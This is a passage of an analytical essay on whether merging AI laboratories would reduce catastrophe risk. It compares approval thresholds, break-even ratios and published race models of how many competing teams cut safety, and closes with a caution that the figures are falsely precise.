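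**Different thresholds.** Laboratories that differ in caution are more dangerous than their average suggests. If the five require estimates of +1, +0.5, 0, −0.5 and −1 before publishing, the average is still zero, but the chance that at least one publishes rises from 57.8% to 73.5%. The most reckless laboratory alone has a 50% chance of publishing. A merger can remove that laboratory's freedom to act, or it can put its chief executive in charge of the whole project. Five careful laboratories are slightly safer than a project in which three reckless people must all approve publication, and much safer than one in which a single reckless person decides. The choice of leaders can therefore matter more than the number of organisations.

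**Harm that adds up.** Two flawed products can harm two sets of customers, even though a second copy of similar weights may do little extra damage. If every mistaken release adds the same harm, the laboratories' average harm depends on their average number of mistaken releases, which is 0.79. The break-even ratio rises to 199 for three independent approvals and to exactly 5 for one real decider. Suppose each laboratory serves a fifth of all users and the merged project serves everyone. Five laboratories that each have a 15.9% chance of harming a fifth of users do the same harm on average as one project with a 15.9% chance of harming them all, so a merger under one decider does not reduce average harm. It also raises the chance that all users are harmed from about 1 in 10,000, if the five laboratories are independent, to 15.9%.

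One free rival outside the merger raises the figure in the project's column from 0.4% to 16.2%. Nearly all of the 16.2% comes from the rival, so more approvals inside the project would barely lower it. The merger still helps, because it removes five of the six people who could have acted alone, but it stops helping if it frightens those outside it into taking more risks.

Whether it would do so depends on the particular governments. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of states competing over dangerous technology, finds that a state that has fallen behind waits until it has caught up before using the technology if its rivals are only moderately hostile or it is not very capable. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence and that the United States should avoid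 provoking it. In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. A merger presented in those terms would be more likely to alarm China than one presented as a way to slow down.

If the danger comes from building a system rather than publishing one, the break-even ratio is only 4.5, no matter how many people approve. The project loses even that advantage if it builds five systems.

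### Race models by number of teams

The calculation so far assumes that a laboratory's caution does not depend on how many rivals it has, but competition could reduce that caution. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that firms that invest heavily in reducing risk may lose ground to firms that put speed first. If competition led each of the five laboratories to publish whenever its estimate exceeded −0.5, the chance of a wrongful release would rise from 57.8% to 84.2%.

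*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how cautious n competing teams would choose to be. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI, which causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. When μ is large, skill matters more than cutting corners. Enmity, e, measures how much teams mind losing. At 0 they don't care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

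Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Each wins with probability 1/n. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning rather than losing is worth s × e to it. But in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The two effects balance when s = μ/(en), so the chance of disaster is

1 − μ/(en),

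or zero if μ is at least en.

In this formula, more enmity can raise the risk as much as more teams can. Five teams with an enmity of 0.4 carry the same risk as two with an enmity of 1. Merging several friendly laboratories into one of two hostile national projects might therefore not reduce the risk.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, they put more of it into speed and less into safety. Beyond a critical number of firms, they race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win. In the model, giving each firm more resources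 always speeds up AGI. It can also make AGI safer when there are few firms, which is a reason to let a merged project keep its members' chips.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) instead assumes that every additional laboratory has its own chips. It covers the period after AI automates machine-learning engineering but before AI surpasses human scientists in every field. During this period, each laboratory chooses how much computing power to use to make AI more capable. Going slower leaves more time for safety research but lowers a laboratory's chance of winning a commercial prize.

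Gan calculates how much an extra month must reduce the hazard, added up over the whole period, before a laboratory will accept the delay. Laboratories under a common rule accept it for a reduction of 0.25%, which makes up for the loss from waiting. Each of three competing laboratories requires 8.3%. Of this, 0.25 percentage points make up for the loss from waiting, 0.5 arise because a laboratory counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, and 7.5 come from the competition for the prize. With two laboratories the figure is 5.0%, and with four it is 10.6%.

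As a result, with two laboratories, they use 11% of their computing power for capability research and the chance of catastrophe is 53%. With three, they use 50% and the chance is 75%. With four or five, they use 95%, the most the model allows, and the chance is 81%. Under a common rule, the laboratories would use 0.06%, take 69 months instead of about 15, and face a 6% chance. If just one of three laboratories slowed to this pace, the risk would fall only from 75% to 57%.

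Gan describes the numbers as illustrative and chose the inputs so that three laboratories have a 75% chance of catastrophe, a figure taken from an AI Futures scenario. If the inputs gave a 25% chance instead, a common rule would lower that chance to 3.8%.

The table compares the two models that give a risk for each number of teams. The figures for Armstrong and colleagues were calculated from their formulas.

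| Model | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues: teams know no capabilities (μ = 1, e = 1) | 50% | 80% |
| Armstrong and colleagues: each team knows only its own (μ = 1, e = 1) | 67% | 83% |
| Armstrong and colleagues: each team knows only its own (μ = 5, e = 0.5) | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Armstrong and colleagues: all teams know all capabilities (μ = 5, e = 0.5) | 9.7% | 21.9% |
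| Gan: baseline | 53% | 81% |

More teams lower the risk in one case, when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are five teams.

Both models favour a merger partly because they assume a single developer would be cautious. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a team with no rivals would take every precaution. Setting the number of laboratories to one in Gan's formula gives the same level of caution as a common rule. Neither model allows for a careful leader who honestly misjudges an AI model, which is the only kind of error in the four-arrangement table. The models and the table therefore measure different benefits of merging.

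A merger that leaves one serious competitor reduces the risk much less in these models. If four of five teams merge, two teams remain, and the risk falls from 80% to 50% in the simplest case of Armstrong and colleagues and from 81% to 53% in Gan's. The break-even ratios are therefore only about 1.6 and 1.5. Gan's common rule reduces the risk far more without any merger, but it has to bind every competitor.

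### Competitors who can respond to each other

In these models, each team chooses its level of caution or speed once. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) instead lets two firms change speed at any time and react to each other. Safety knowledge improves at a steady rate, and a firm that gets ahead of it exposes both firms to a disaster that would end their profits. If the risk is low, both race. If it is high, the leader pauses until safety catches up. At intermediate risk, either pattern can last. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) finds similar ranges of risk in a simpler game, where unsafe development is faster but can make the winner lose everything. If each player must be always safe or always unsafe, the only stable outcome is for both to be unsafe when the maximum chance of that loss is below about 52%, and for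 both to be safe when it is above about 92%.

Two competitors might therefore restrain themselves without a merger or a regulator if they agree that the danger is great. Models give different results on whether seeing each other's progress helps. Armstrong and colleagues find that the outcome is safest when no team knows its own or its rivals' capabilities, because a team that sees a close rival cuts its precautions to stay ahead. Fudenberg and Koh find that hiding progress makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival reacts. Real laboratories can react to each other, which is a reason to give Fudenberg and Koh's result more weight, though their model has only two firms.

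Fear of exposure can also restrain competitors. In *To regulate or not* (2019), teams share a market in proportion to their speed, but a team that neglects safety may be found out, in which case it earns nothing from its products that round. A merger would weaken this deterrent if it left fewer outsiders able to notice the neglect.

Experiments offer little evidence about how the number of teams affects safety. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had AI models play a race game with two to five players. Unsafe choices did not rise steadily with group size, and the pattern differed between models. But when one model was tested on the game itself, it worked out the effect of a move correctly only 22% of the time, so its choices may be poor evidence about strategy. In an earlier experiment with pairs of people, players who had fallen behind tended to take more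 risks, although this finding came from exploratory analyses. If laboratories behave the same way, a gap between competitors could be as dangerous as their number.

### False precision

These figures look far more exact than anyone's knowledge of AI laboratories justifies. Nobody has measured V for a real model, or the chance that an employee leaks one. Changing V from −1 to −0.5 lowers the break-even ratio for three independent approvals from 145 to 29, and changing it to −2 raises the ratio to about 9,200. The result also depends on whether all three approvals are independent or two are nominal, so supporters and opponents of a merger can each assume whichever favours their side.

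The calculation can show which facts would change the answer, even though the ratio of 145 is useless as an estimate. When V ranges from −0.5 to −2, the ratio with one real decider stays between 2.7 and 4.8. At each of the three values of V, making the other two approvals real and independent changes the ratio more than going from two laboratories to twenty does. The supporter and the opponent of a merger can then ask whether the approvers would really say no, instead of arguing about how many laboratories there should be.

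A project's records could provide some evidence of whether its approver reads the reports. An approver with the error rates used here would wrongly reject 15.9% of good proposals, and so would approve twenty good ones in a row only 3.2% of the time. A real approver who has approved twenty in a row may be unusually accurate, or staff may have fixed the problems before asking, but it would be worth checking whether that person reads the reports.
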